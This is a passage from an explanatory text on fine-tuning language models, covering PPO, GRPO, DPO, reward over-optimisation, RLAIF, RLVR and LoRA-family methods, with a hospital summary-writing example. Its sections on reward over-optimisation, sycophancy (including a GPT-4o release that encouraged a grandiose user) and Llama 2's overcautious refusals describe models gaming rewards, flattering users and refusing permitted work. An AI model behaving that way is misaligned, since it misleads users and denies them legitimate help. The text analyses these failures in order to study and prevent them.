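A log-ratio of 5 means the policy is about 148 times as likely as the reference model to write that exact answer. Over 100 tokens, this takes only a 5% rise in the probability of each token. For answer B, the rise is about 13% per token.

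### PPO and GRPO

The objective defines what to maximise but not how to change the weights. Training can't follow the gradient directly through the answer, because the answer is a series of discrete choices. Instead, it samples answers from the model, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make the higher-scoring ones more likely.

Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm from earlier work on games and robots. One round goes roughly like this:

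1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the software records the probability of each token.
2. The reward model scores each complete answer, and the software subtracts the KL penalty token by token.
3. A value model, which is another network of similar design, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The difference between the actual result and this prediction is the token's advantage.
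4. The software raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one, within a limit.
5. After one to four such updates, the policy writes fresh answers and the round starts again.

The limit in the fourth step is what distinguishes PPO from simpler methods. If ρ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote it, and A is its advantage, PPO maximises

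min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where "clip" cuts ρ off at the two limits. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10. PPO pushes it up to 0.12 and then stops pushing until the next round. If its advantage was negative, the push stops at 0.08. Updates aimed at other tokens can still carry it further, so clipping limits the incentive to move and not the movement itself. It also leaves mistakes correctable. If a good token has dropped to 0.07, the upward push stays on.

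A reward model trained on complete answers can give almost any score to an answer cut off by the length limit, so developers commonly score only the answers that finish and give the rest a fixed penalty.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in DeepSeekMath, drops the value model. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 3 give advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Clipping works as in PPO, and the KL penalty becomes a separate term in the loss.

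GRPO saves memory and avoids training a value model, which is hard to do well. However, it gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a summary is good except for one invented dose, any penalty for the dose applies equally to the correct sentences. PPO can in principle put more of the penalty on the dose if its value model is accurate.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify trivial differences in reward. Rewards of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 give the same advantages as 1, 2, 2 and 3, although differences as small as those in the first set may just be noise in the reward model. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, but according to Lambert, this reduces the weight of hard problems for which only one answer in the group was correct, and the model can learn a lot from those.

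With either algorithm, the policy also learns from its own bad answers. If it sometimes invents a dose, reinforcement learning can directly lower the probability of that error, which never appears in an SFT dataset of correct summaries.

### InstructGPT and its labellers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing those who did well on a screening test. They worked with three sets of prompts, most of which came from OpenAI's customers.

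| Use | Prompts | Human work |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 13,000 | Writing an answer |
| Reward model | 33,000 | Ranking four to nine answers |
| Policy optimisation | 31,000 | None |

The labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, close to the 73% agreement among researchers in earlier work on summaries. A reward model can in principle be right more often than labellers agree with one another. If every comparison were equally hard and each labeller sided with the majority view 84% of the time, two labellers would agree on about 73% of pairs, but a model that always predicted the majority view would match individual choices 84% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers whose data they had trained on and 69.6% of choices by others. Some of the remaining error probably came from the models rather than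 from disagreement among labellers, though real comparisons vary in difficulty, so the highest achievable accuracy could be below 84%.

In the best-known result, labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This is weak evidence of how much the small model knew, because GPT-3 was a base model and many of the test prompts were instructions. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples.

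A fairer test of RLHF itself is the comparison with the SFT model of the same size, which had already learned to follow instructions. InstructGPT won 73.4% of those comparisons, so the reward model and policy optimisation added a good deal to what the written answers had taught. (The final version also trained on some pretraining text during policy optimisation, to limit forgetting.)

The result that matters more for our hospital is on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the source. InstructGPT made something up in 21% of these answers and GPT-3 in 41%. This is a large improvement, but a model that invents content in about one answer in five would be unusable on a ward.

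Ouyang and colleagues say that they fitted InstructGPT to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers. Labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, which is reassuring, but the new labellers came from the same two suppliers. The instructions to labellers also changed, from prioritising helpfulness to the user during training to prioritising truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

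### DPO: the same objective without a reward model

Policy optimisation is awkward to run, with several models in memory and constant generation of text. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in 2023, reduces it to something close to ordinary fine-tuning. The derivation starts from the same objective. Dividing it by −β turns the maximum into a minimum:

minimise E[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β].

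The two terms combine into the logarithm of π(y|x) divided by π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β). That denominator is the reference model's probability, scaled up for answers with high rewards. It isn't a proper probability, because it doesn't add up to one over all answers. Call its sum Z(x) and divide by it:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between π and π*, minus log Z(x). Z(x) doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence has its minimum of zero when its two distributions are the same. So π* is the optimal policy.

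Suppose there are only two possible answers, with rewards of 2.0 and 0.5, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. With β = 1, the optimal policy produces the better answer 82% of the time, which is also how often labellers would choose it. With β = 0.1, the odds in favour of the better answer rise to e^15, or more than three million to one.

None of this is usable directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every answer the model could possibly write. DPO gets round the problem by solving the equation for the reward:

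r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The reward-model loss needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and it cancels. Putting the policy under training in the place of π* gives the DPO loss:

L = −log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-ratio of the chosen answer to 5 and lowers that of the rejected answer to −10, the difference scaled by β = 0.1 is 1.5, and the loss is 0.20, as in the reward-model example.

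Log-ratios of −5 and −20 would also give a loss of 0.20. The chosen answer would then be 148 times less likely than before, but the loss would be the same because the rejected answer has fallen further. Lambert reports that this often happens in practice. The lost probability can go to answers that appear in no pair and that nobody has judged. Adding an ordinary next-token loss on the chosen answer helps keep its probability up.

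In PPO or GRPO, the policy would soon generate some of those unjudged answers, and the reward model would score them. Basic DPO lacks this check because the policy generates nothing during training. It learns from a fixed set of pairs, often generated by other models, that may not include the mistakes it currently makes. Online versions of DPO restore the check by having the current policy generate new pairs for a judge to compare, but they are more complex.

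The practical importance of this is less clear than the argument suggests. Lambert cites several comparisons in which reinforcement learning beat DPO only slightly, and thinks the choice of algorithm matters far less than the data and the starting model. In the 2026 talk, Lambert says DPO achieves about 80% or more of the final performance at a much lower cost, but this is a practitioner's estimate, not a measurement.

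Evidence also conflicts on whether the answers need to come from the model being trained. Tülu 3 included the model's own answers in the pairs and found that this helped. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took every chosen answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and every rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version, reasoning that a clear difference in quality matters more than which model wrote the answers. For a first attempt, the hospital could reasonably use DPO and move to reinforcement learning only if clinicians kept finding faults that the pairs didn't cover.

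### When the reward stops tracking quality

A reward model approximates human judgement imperfectly, and policy optimisation favours any answer that scores well, whatever the reason. Early in training, the easiest way to raise the score is usually to give a better answer. Later it may be to give a longer or more confident one, or to include a rare token that happens to score well. In reward over-optimisation, the reward keeps rising while real quality levels off and then falls. This differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimised policy can score well on new prompts too, because the error is in the reward model.

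Lambert describes an experiment in which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) showed the effect. They split a set of human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and used the other only to check the results. Scores from both models rose at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model's score no longer carried over to the second's.

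The experiment probably understates the problem. Both reward models learned from the same kind of labeller, so they will have shared some errors. If all the labellers overrated long answers, both scores would have kept rising as the answers grew longer.

Lambert regards over-optimisation as unavoidable with a learned reward, so the practical aim is to delay it and stop training in time. The KL penalty is the standard tool. Another is to train several reward models and use, for example, the lowest of their scores, since an odd answer is less likely to get too high a score from all of them. A third is to collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers, so that the reward model is trained on the kinds of answers the policy now gives. Meta gathered its Llama 2 comparisons in 14 stages. The hospital could use a KL penalty and also have clinicians periodically compare new summaries with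 old ones without knowing which are which. Once the clinicians stop preferring the new summaries, a rising reward does not justify further training.

### Flattery of the rater

Some errors come from the human raters rather than the reward model. Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so a policy trained on their choices can learn to agree with users even when they are wrong. This is usually called sycophancy.

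A slight bias among raters can become a fixed habit in the model. If raters pick the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, an accurate reward model will score that answer 0.41 higher. If the reference model agreed half the time, the formula for the optimal policy with β = 0.1 gives odds of e^4.05, or about 58 to 1, in favor of agreeing. The policy would therefore agree in 98% of such cases. Real training stops short of the exact optimum but moves the policy in the same direction.

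In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that showed how far sycophancy can go. When one user wrote that they felt like both a "god" and a "prophet", the model called this "incredibly powerful" and encouraged it. This product failure wasn't a controlled test, so it doesn't show how much of the behaviour came from human preferences.

In an experiment Lambert describes, Chen and colleagues (2025) prompted a model to be sycophantic and then to avoid sycophancy, recorded its internal activations in both cases, and took the difference between the averages, which they call a persona vector. Adding this vector to the activations while the model was writing produced anything from mild agreeableness to absurd flattery, depending on the amount added, and subtracting it suppressed the trait. Researchers can also use the vector to find training examples that are likely to make a model more sycophantic,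 including some that a text-only filter would miss.

It is better to remove the bias from the comparisons before the reward model learns it than to subtract a vector, which leaves the cause in place and has to be done at every token. Screening of this kind can help, and so can including pairs in which the chosen answer politely contradicts the user. Lambert also mentions that John Schulman, one of the inventors of PPO, has asked whether the person who wrote the prompt should also judge the answers. In our hospital, a physician who suspects pneumonia may prefer the summary that treats pneumonia as settled, while a colleague who had only the notes would have less reason to prefer it.

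### AI feedback and verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another language model makes the comparisons, and the rest of the procedure can stay the same. Anthropic introduced the term in 2022 with Constitutional AI, in which a model receives a prompt, two answers and a written principle, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. People still decide what counts as good, but by writing principles rather than judging each pair.

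Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human comparison costs a dollar or more, and one from a leading model costs less than a cent. Human judgements are noisy, but much of the noise averages out over many raters. An AI judge is consistent, but it is biased towards long answers and text like its own, among other things. These biases affect every label, so more data won't remove them. Some studies got the best results by sending the hard cases to people and the rest to a model. For our hospital, that model would have to run locally.

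AI judges can also score a single answer against a rubric, without comparing it to another answer. This suits tasks with several criteria that someone can specify in advance, such as whether a summary lists every change in medication.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program rather than a learned reward model checks the answer, for instance by comparing a calculation's result with the known solution or by running tests on code. RLVR uses the same algorithms as RLHF, and GRPO is common in both. Because RLVR has no reward model whose errors the policy could exploit, many developers drop the KL penalty. In *Q&A 3*, Lambert recalls that Tülu 3 learned mathematics this way without getting worse at other things. DeepSeek-R1's objective, however, kept the penalty.

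An exact reward also allows much longer training. Olmo 3.1's RLVR run lasted about 28 days, and the scores were still rising when it had to stop. But the reward is exact only for what the program checks. A program that checks whether a discharge summary has the right headings in the right order would still pass a summary full of errors.

### What learned preferences are used for in 2026

RLVR has taken over much of the attention and computing power that RLHF once had. In the March 2026 talk, Lambert says human preferences "haven't gone away" but are changing more slowly and outside the industry's main focus. AI judges now often make the comparisons. Nvidia has used both human comparisons and model judgements for its recent Nemotron models, and many companies still see good human data as an advantage over their competitors.

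Learned preferences remain useful where no program can check the answer, most clearly in judging tone. A curt list of instructions and a calm, sympathetic reply may give the same advice to a user panicking about a presentation the next day, but most people can say which they would prefer. Helpfulness is similar because it includes guessing what the user needs, choosing what to leave out, and knowing when to stop. Companies also use preference training to shape a model's character and to fit its answers to a particular product.

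Refusals are harder, because a model can err by refusing harmless requests or by answering harmful ones. Around 2023, Llama 2's chat model refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process, on the grounds that harming the process would be unethical. Critics blamed "too much RLHF". Lambert thinks the developers' guidelines for the data and the instructions given to the deployed model were more to blame. The usual fix is to change the training data.

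The same problem can arise with the hospital's rule against guessing a missing dose. Suppose clinicians compare summaries only for patients whose notes lack a dose, and always choose the summary that marks the dose as missing. The reward model may learn to favor summaries with marked gaps, and the policy may start leaving out doses that are in the notes. The comparisons also need to include cases in which the notes give the dose and the better summary states it.

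A short program can reward the fixed order of headings without clinicians. For DPO, the hospital can have a model write each summary twice, once with the instruction about headings and once without. The first version serves as the chosen answer and the second as the rejected one, and the prompt includes the instruction for both.

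## Parameter-efficient fine-tuning

The DPO run that trains the hospital's model to keep its headings in order could update all 8 billion weights. It could instead use parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) to train a few million new weights and leave the original ones unchanged. The weights that PEFT trains are called the adapter. They are usually new, but some methods train existing weights instead, such as the constants that each layer adds to its outputs.

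The software applies gradients only to the adapter, whatever loss the team chooses. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), who introduced low-rank adaptation in *LoRA*, call their method "agnostic to training objective". They trained adapters with the next-token loss on tasks such as summarising conversations and turning questions into database queries. *CrossVLA* (2026) uses the same kind of adapter with DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model that controls robots. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, used RLVR to train adapters on mathematics problems.

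Freezing the weights can also save memory in DPO and RLHF. If the adapter sits on top of the reference model, switching the adapter off restores the reference model, so the software doesn't need to load a second copy.

### How LoRA works

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices. A layer takes a list of numbers x and multiplies it by a matrix W. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of W, whereas LoRA keeps W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

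W′ = W + (α/r)BA.

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, B is 4,096 × r and A is r × 4,096, where r is the rank. The team sets the constant α in advance, often to 16 or 32.

A three-by-three example illustrates the restriction at rank 1. If B is the column (1, 2, 0) and A is the row (3, 0, 1), their product BA has the rows (3, 0, 1), (6, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0). Six trained numbers determine all nine entries, but every row has to be a multiple of A. At rank 2, each row could be any linear combination of two trained rows, and at rank 3 the product could be any three-by-three matrix.

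Training starts with small random numbers in A and zeros in B. Their product is therefore zero, and the first predictions are identical to those of the unchanged model. The first update changes only B, because the gradient on A contains B as a factor and is zero while B is zero. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change.

The division by r makes it easier to try different ranks. BA is a sum of r pieces, each the product of one column of B and one row of A, and dividing by r turns the sum into an average. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, the early learning curves for different ranks were so close that the team worried a bug had made the software ignore the rank.

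After training, the team can compute W + (α/r)BA once and store the result in place of W. The merged model runs at the same speed as the original.

### Savings in arithmetic and memory

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 16, A and B have 65,536 entries each, so LoRA trains 131,072 parameters, or 0.8% of the full matrix's 16.8 million. The share is similar for a whole model. *Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) counts 43.6 million trained parameters for a rank-16 adapter on Qwen 3 8B, about 0.5% of the model's weights.

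The arithmetic falls by much less. For each token, full fine-tuning does three jobs with an N × N matrix, and each takes N² multiply-adds (one multiplication and one addition):

1. It multiplies the input by W to get the layer's output.
2. It passes the gradient back through W to the layer below.
3. It computes the gradient for every weight in W.

LoRA still has to do the first two, since both the input and the gradient pass through W, but it skips the third because W won't change. It also does all three jobs for A and B, which have Nr entries each, and that adds 6Nr. The comparison is therefore

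3N² for full fine-tuning against 2N² + 6Nr for LoRA.

With N = 4,096 and r = 16, the two figures are 50.3 million and 33.9 million, so the second is slightly more than two thirds of the first. The saving would disappear at a rank of N/6, about 683.

Hu and colleagues measured a smaller gain in practice. When they trained GPT-3, LoRA raised the speed on each GPU from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second, or about a quarter less time per token. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) states that LoRA adds arithmetic during training. That is true of the forward pass, but it leaves out the weight gradients that LoRA no longer computes. The paper also reports that the overhead is most noticeable on a single GPU, so a small team may not finish a third sooner.

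Memory use falls much further because training stores extra values only for the weights it changes. Most teams train with Adam, an algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight using running averages of its gradient and squared gradient. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) cites the memory needed for these averages as a key motive for LoRA. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) gives a rule of thumb of 16 GB per billion parameters for full fine-tuning, or 16 bytes per weight. A typical breakdown is 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 8 for the two averages and 4 for a more precise copy of the weight.

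A frozen weight needs only the first 2 bytes, because it is used in the computation but never updated, and so needs no gradient or optimizer state. For the matrix above, full fine-tuning takes 268 MB. LoRA takes 33.6 MB for W and 2.1 MB for the adapter, including its gradients and optimizer state, which is 87% less in total.

Hu and colleagues reduced the memory for training GPT-3 from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. The 175 billion weights alone take up 350 GB at 16 bits each, so a smaller adapter couldn't have reduced the total further.

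### QLoRA

*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) compresses the frozen weights to 4 bits each, enough to distinguish 16 values, and trains a 16-bit LoRA adapter on top of them.

The software splits the weights into blocks of 64 and divides each block by its largest absolute value, so that every number lies between −1 and 1. It then rounds each number to the nearest of 16 fixed levels. If the largest absolute value in a block is 0.08, a weight of 0.02 becomes 0.25, which is rounded to the nearest level, about 0.246. Multiplying by 0.08 then restores the weight as 0.0197. The levels are closer together near zero because most weights in a trained model are small.

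Each block also stores its largest value, which at 32 bits adds half a bit per weight. Dettmers and colleagues compressed these values too, reducing the overhead to 0.127 bits per weight. This saves about 3 GB on a 65-billion-parameter model.

QLoRA converts the 4-bit weights back to 16 bits before each multiplication, so it saves storage but not arithmetic. The gradients pass through the converted weights to A and B, and the stored 4-bit values never change.

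| One 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | Parameters trained | Multiply-adds per token | Memory for weights and training records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 16.8 million | 50.3 million | 268 MB |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 131,072 | 33.9 million | 36 MB |
| QLoRA, rank 16 | 131,072 | 33.9 million, plus conversion | 11 MB |

These figures leave out activations, the intermediate results that the software keeps for the backward pass, which take up more memory as the text gets longer. For the 65-billion-parameter model, Dettmers and colleagues report that full fine-tuning needs more than 780 GB in total and QLoRA less than 48 GB, with no loss of quality in their tests. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the 4-bit weights took 5,048 MB and the adapter's weights only 26 MB, so choosing a very low rank saves almost no memory.

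### DoRA

Weight-decomposed low-rank adaptation (DoRA) separates the length of a set of weights from its direction. Take an output neuron, one of the numbers a layer produces, and suppose its two incoming weights are 3 and 4. As a vector they have length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). DoRA uses a LoRA update to change the direction and trains the length m as a separate number:

w′ = m (w + Δw)/‖w + Δw‖,

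where w is the neuron's frozen weights, Δw is its row of (α/r)BA, and the bars stand for length. If the update adds another (3, 4), plain LoRA doubles the weights to (6, 8). DoRA leaves them at (3, 4), since the direction is the same, and only a change in m can make them larger.

According to *ChainDoRA* (2026), the idea behind DoRA came from observing that full fine-tuning and LoRA change length and direction in different ways. A team can still merge the result into W. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that DoRA adds exactly one free scaling factor per output neuron to what LoRA can express, which adds 4,096 parameters for our matrix.

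DoRA's main drawback is that it uses more memory than LoRA. When He and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with both methods at rank 8, peak memory was 30.1 GB with LoRA and 52.8 GB with DoRA. DoRA needs more because the software must build the whole adapted matrix before measuring lengths. Recomputing intermediate results during the backward pass, instead of storing them, reduces the difference.

### Inserted layers and trained prompts

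Older PEFT methods add parts to the model instead of changing its matrices. Adapter layers are small networks inserted between the existing layers. Each one compresses its input into a much shorter vector, applies a nonlinear function and expands the vector again. Because of the nonlinear function, an adapter layer can't be merged into W, so it has to run every time the model produces a token.

The delay can be disproportionate to the few added parameters, because a GPU is fast when it runs many computations in parallel, and an inserted layer can't start until the layer before it finishes. Hu and colleagues timed GPT-2 medium on a single short text. A pass took 19.8 milliseconds without inserted layers and 23.9 or 25.8 with them, depending on the design. When the model processed 32 longer texts at once, the inserted layers added only 2% to 3% to the time.

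Prompt tuning leaves the model's layers unchanged and trains a few vectors that are placed before the input's word vectors. Twenty of them in a model of width 4,096 have 81,920 parameters in total. Prefix tuning acts on attention, the part of each layer that lets a token draw on earlier ones. Each earlier token has a key, which affects how much weight it gets, and a value, which is what it contributes. Prefix tuning adds trained keys and values, as if extra tokens had come before the text.

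In both methods, the artificial tokens take up space that the document could have used and add work to each request. Hu and colleagues also found prefix tuning hard to train, since adding parameters sometimes made the results worse.

### Do the newer variants beat plain LoRA?

Researchers have proposed dozens of improvements on LoRA, often reporting large gains. The DoRA paper, for example, reported a 37.2% improvement on commonsense questions. Lee, Ko and colleagues suspected that the comparisons with LoRA were unfair. In *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), they reviewed 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 presented results at a single fixed learning rate. Only one paper had tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together.

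They then compared plain LoRA with nine variants, tuning the learning rate for each. The models had 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, and the tasks were mathematics, code, commonsense questions and instruction following. At their best learning rates, all the methods scored within about 1 to 2 percentage points of one another.

Results for Gemma 3 1B on mathematics show that using a fixed learning rate can be misleading. PiSSA is a LoRA variant that initializes A and B from the largest components of W instead of with random numbers and zeros.

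| Learning rate | LoRA | DoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000063 | 13.2% | 13.5% | 18.1% |
| 0.0002 | 17.5% | 17.7% | 20.7% |
| 0.00063 | 20.5% | 20.8% | 19.1% |
| 0.002 | 13.3% | 13.5% | 9.6% |

PiSSA beats LoRA by three points at a learning rate of 0.0002 but loses to it at 0.00063, so the result of a comparison at only one of these rates depends on which is used. The best scores in the table are almost the same for all three methods. DoRA had a small advantage at low ranks, at most 1.1 points on mathematics, at rank 8.

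He et al. reached the same conclusion after testing 20 LoRA variants in more than 3,000 experiments. On grade-school mathematics at a learning rate of 0.000001, the variant LoRA-GA scored 64.1% and plain LoRA scored 52.8%. With each method at its best learning rate, the top variant scored 75.59% and plain LoRA scored 75.51%. They ran each experiment with only one random seed, so the 0.08-point difference is not evidence that the top variant is better.

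Reinforcement learning may be an exception. Yin and colleagues tested a dozen methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and DoRA averaged 46.6% on six sets of mathematics problems, against 42.5% for LoRA. They tell readers to "stop using LoRA for RLVR training". But their main comparison used the same learning rate for every method, and when they varied it for LoRA, they tried only lower values. Halving LoRA's rank to 16 raised its score to 43.9%, closing a third of the gap. On a 7-billion-parameter model, DoRA led by 0.2 points.

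Kazakov and Javat give a better reason to consider DoRA. On hard mathematics problems, plain LoRA dropped from 73.1% at rank 64 to 4.7% at rank 128, while DoRA worked over a wider range of the settings they tried. But they tested DoRA only up to rank 64, and they acknowledge that Thinking Machines Lab saw no such collapse under a different recipe.

The hospital should therefore start with plain LoRA and use any spare training runs to try several learning rates. If LoRA proves unstable, a variant is worth testing, but the variant needs its own learning rate search.

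### Why so few parameters can be enough

LoRA grew out of a finding about how little has to change when a pretrained model learns a new task. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained only d numbers and used a fixed random rule P to spread them over all the model's weights:

new weights = old weights + P(d trained numbers).

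"Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning" defines a task's intrinsic dimension as the smallest number of trainable parameters, d, that reaches 90% of the score from full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy, the target is 76.5%.

RoBERTa-Large, which has 355 million parameters, needed only 207 trained numbers to reach the target on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. On a similar test with about 100 times as many examples, it needed 774. This number tended to be lower in larger models and fell steadily during pretraining. Aghajanyan and colleagues take this to mean that pretraining compresses language tasks, so that a good model needs only a short description of a new task.

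The 90% target makes the result look a little stronger than it is. About two thirds of the sentence pairs in the first test have the same meaning, so a model that always answered yes would already be most of the way to the target. The tests were also simple classification tasks that drew on what the model had learned in pretraining, so the result is much weaker evidence about teaching a model a language it has hardly seen.

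Hu and colleagues turned the idea into the hypothesis that the change a weight matrix W needs during adaptation has a low rank, even though W itself usually has full rank. This hypothesis doesn't follow from a low intrinsic dimension. For example, making every weight in W 1% larger takes a single number, but that change has the same rank as W, so LoRA at a low rank couldn't reproduce it. LoRA's success is evidence that low-rank changes are often good enough, not that full fine-tuning makes low-rank changes. In its *LoRA Primer*, the guide to its training service, Thinking Machines Lab plays down the low rank and prefers to think of LoRA as a random projection that happens to be efficient to compute.

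### What people use it for

The most common reason to use PEFT is a shortage of hardware. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) describes adapting a general language model to predict what proteins do, using QLoRA to reduce memory use enough to fit on a single ordinary GPU. The GPU still needs enough memory to hold the frozen model.

PEFT also lets a company keep many versions of a model for different customers. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 fully fine-tuned copies of GPT-3 would take up 35 TB, while one copy with 100 adapters would need 354 GB. Each adapter was only 35 MB because they had adapted just two kinds of matrix, at rank 4. At rank 16 on every layer, an adapter for the hospital's 8-billion-parameter model would be about 87 MB at 16 bits per number. Separate adapters for ten departments would add less than 1 GB in total to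 the 16 GB model.

Serving many adapters at once requires leaving them unmerged. A merged model is as fast as the original, but it can handle requests for only one version. Without merging, the server runs the frozen weights for every request and adds the right BA. At rank 16 this takes about 0.8% more arithmetic in our matrix, though the many small multiplications can increase the running time by more than that. Thinking Machines Lab notes that common serving software can already mix requests for different adapters in one batch. Keeping adapters unmerged also makes a mistake easy for the hospital to undo, because deleting the cardiology adapter restores the original model for cardiologists and changes nothing for anyone else.

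Low memory use also makes experiments cheaper. Dettmers and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models to compare datasets and settings, and found that 9,000 good conversations made a better chatbot than 450,000 examples from a larger collection. A team can use LoRA to choose its data this way even if it plans to train every weight in the final run.

### When full fine-tuning is worth its cost

Full fine-tuning makes most sense when there is a great deal to learn. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* gives a very rough rule for supervised training: LoRA should do well if the adapter has at least as many parameters as there are tokens that count toward the loss. If the hospital collects 5,000 example summaries of 400 tokens each, it has 2 million such tokens, so a rank-16 adapter, with 43.6 million parameters, is more than large enough. A year of the hospital's letters, at 50 million tokens,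 would need about rank 32.

Meditron's medical corpus has 46.7 billion tokens, almost six times the number of weights in an 8-billion-parameter model. No adapter could satisfy the rule for a corpus that large, and continual pretraining at this scale is the clearest case for training every weight. LoRA still learns when a dataset exceeds the rule's limit, but it learns less from each step, so a team that is only slightly over can try a higher rank first.

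The cost of full fine-tuning is also easier to justify if the team already has the hardware and needs only one version of the model for a long time. A LoRA model runs just as fast once its adapter is merged into the base weights, so inference speed isn't a reason to choose full fine-tuning.

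## How well small updates work under each objective

An adapter can match full fine-tuning when the model has little to learn from the training. This is usually true of SFT on a modest dataset and of reinforcement learning with one score per answer, but it isn't true of continual pretraining on billions of tokens. The evidence for reinforcement learning comes mostly from mathematics problems, so it is less certain that an adapter can match full fine-tuning in RLHF.

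### Code and mathematics on Llama 2

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) ran the first careful test in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B, a base model, on code and on mathematics, using both continual pretraining and SFT for each. For continual pretraining they used up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. For SFT they used 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers, or 103 million tokens of mathematics, and went through them up to 16 times. They searched for the best learning rate for each method and tried LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256.

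Two benchmarks measured learning: HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems with automatic tests, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The average score on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and elementary science measured forgetting. The table gives the best score on the new task and a general score from late in training.

| Training | New task, full fine-tuning | New task, LoRA at rank 256 | General tests, full fine-tuning | General tests, LoRA |
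|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual pretraining on code | 0.263 | 0.224 | 0.545 | 0.617 |
| SFT on code | 0.497 | 0.498 | 0.414 | 0.509 (rank 64) |
| Continual pretraining on mathematics | 0.293 | 0.203 | 0.613 | 0.616 |
| SFT on mathematics | 0.642 | 0.634 | 0.559 | 0.567 |

In continual pretraining on code, the rank-256 adapter needed all 20 billion tokens to reach roughly the score that full fine-tuning had after 4 billion. In mathematics, the adapter never reached full fine-tuning's 4-billion-token score. The gap widened with more data in both fields.

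In SFT, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on code and came within a point of it on mathematics. Lower ranks were not always enough. After four passes over the code data, rank 16 scored 0.358 and rank 64 scored 0.417, well below full fine-tuning's 0.497. But on a broad mixture of conversations and everyday tasks, even low ranks matched full fine-tuning in chat quality.

The rule of thumb in *LoRA Primer*, at least one adapter parameter per training token, explains much of this. A rank-256 adapter on Llama-2-7B has about 640 million parameters, which works out to 31 tokens per parameter in continual pretraining and about a tenth of a token in SFT on code. But having enough parameters doesn't guarantee a good result. The rank-64 adapter still fell short with 160 million parameters, more than twice the number of tokens in the code dataset.

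Biderman and colleagues also subtracted the weights before full fine-tuning from the weights after it. Capturing most of the difference required a rank 10 to 100 times that of a typical adapter, and the required rank grew as training went on. This counts against the hypothesis that fine-tuning needs only a low-rank change, at least for code and mathematics. But the extra rank was not necessarily all useful, since LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning in SFT on code.

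LoRA caused clearly less forgetting than full fine-tuning on code, but only slightly less on mathematics. In continual pretraining on mathematics, full fine-tuning learned much more and forgot about the same amount, so the only benefit of freezing the weights was that training needed fewer resources.

### Conditions for parity in supervised training

In 2025, John Schulman and others at Thinking Machines Lab studied when LoRA starts to perform worse than full fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models at ranks from 1 to 512, searching for the best learning rate in each case. They measured loss on text instead of test scores because loss gives smoother curves.

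On two supervised datasets, one for following instructions and one of worked reasoning, high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning had nearly the same learning curve. Lower-rank adapters followed that curve for a while and then fell behind, with the lowest ranks falling behind soonest. They kept improving, but more slowly. An adapter that is too small therefore needs extra training steps but doesn't impose a fixed limit on the loss.

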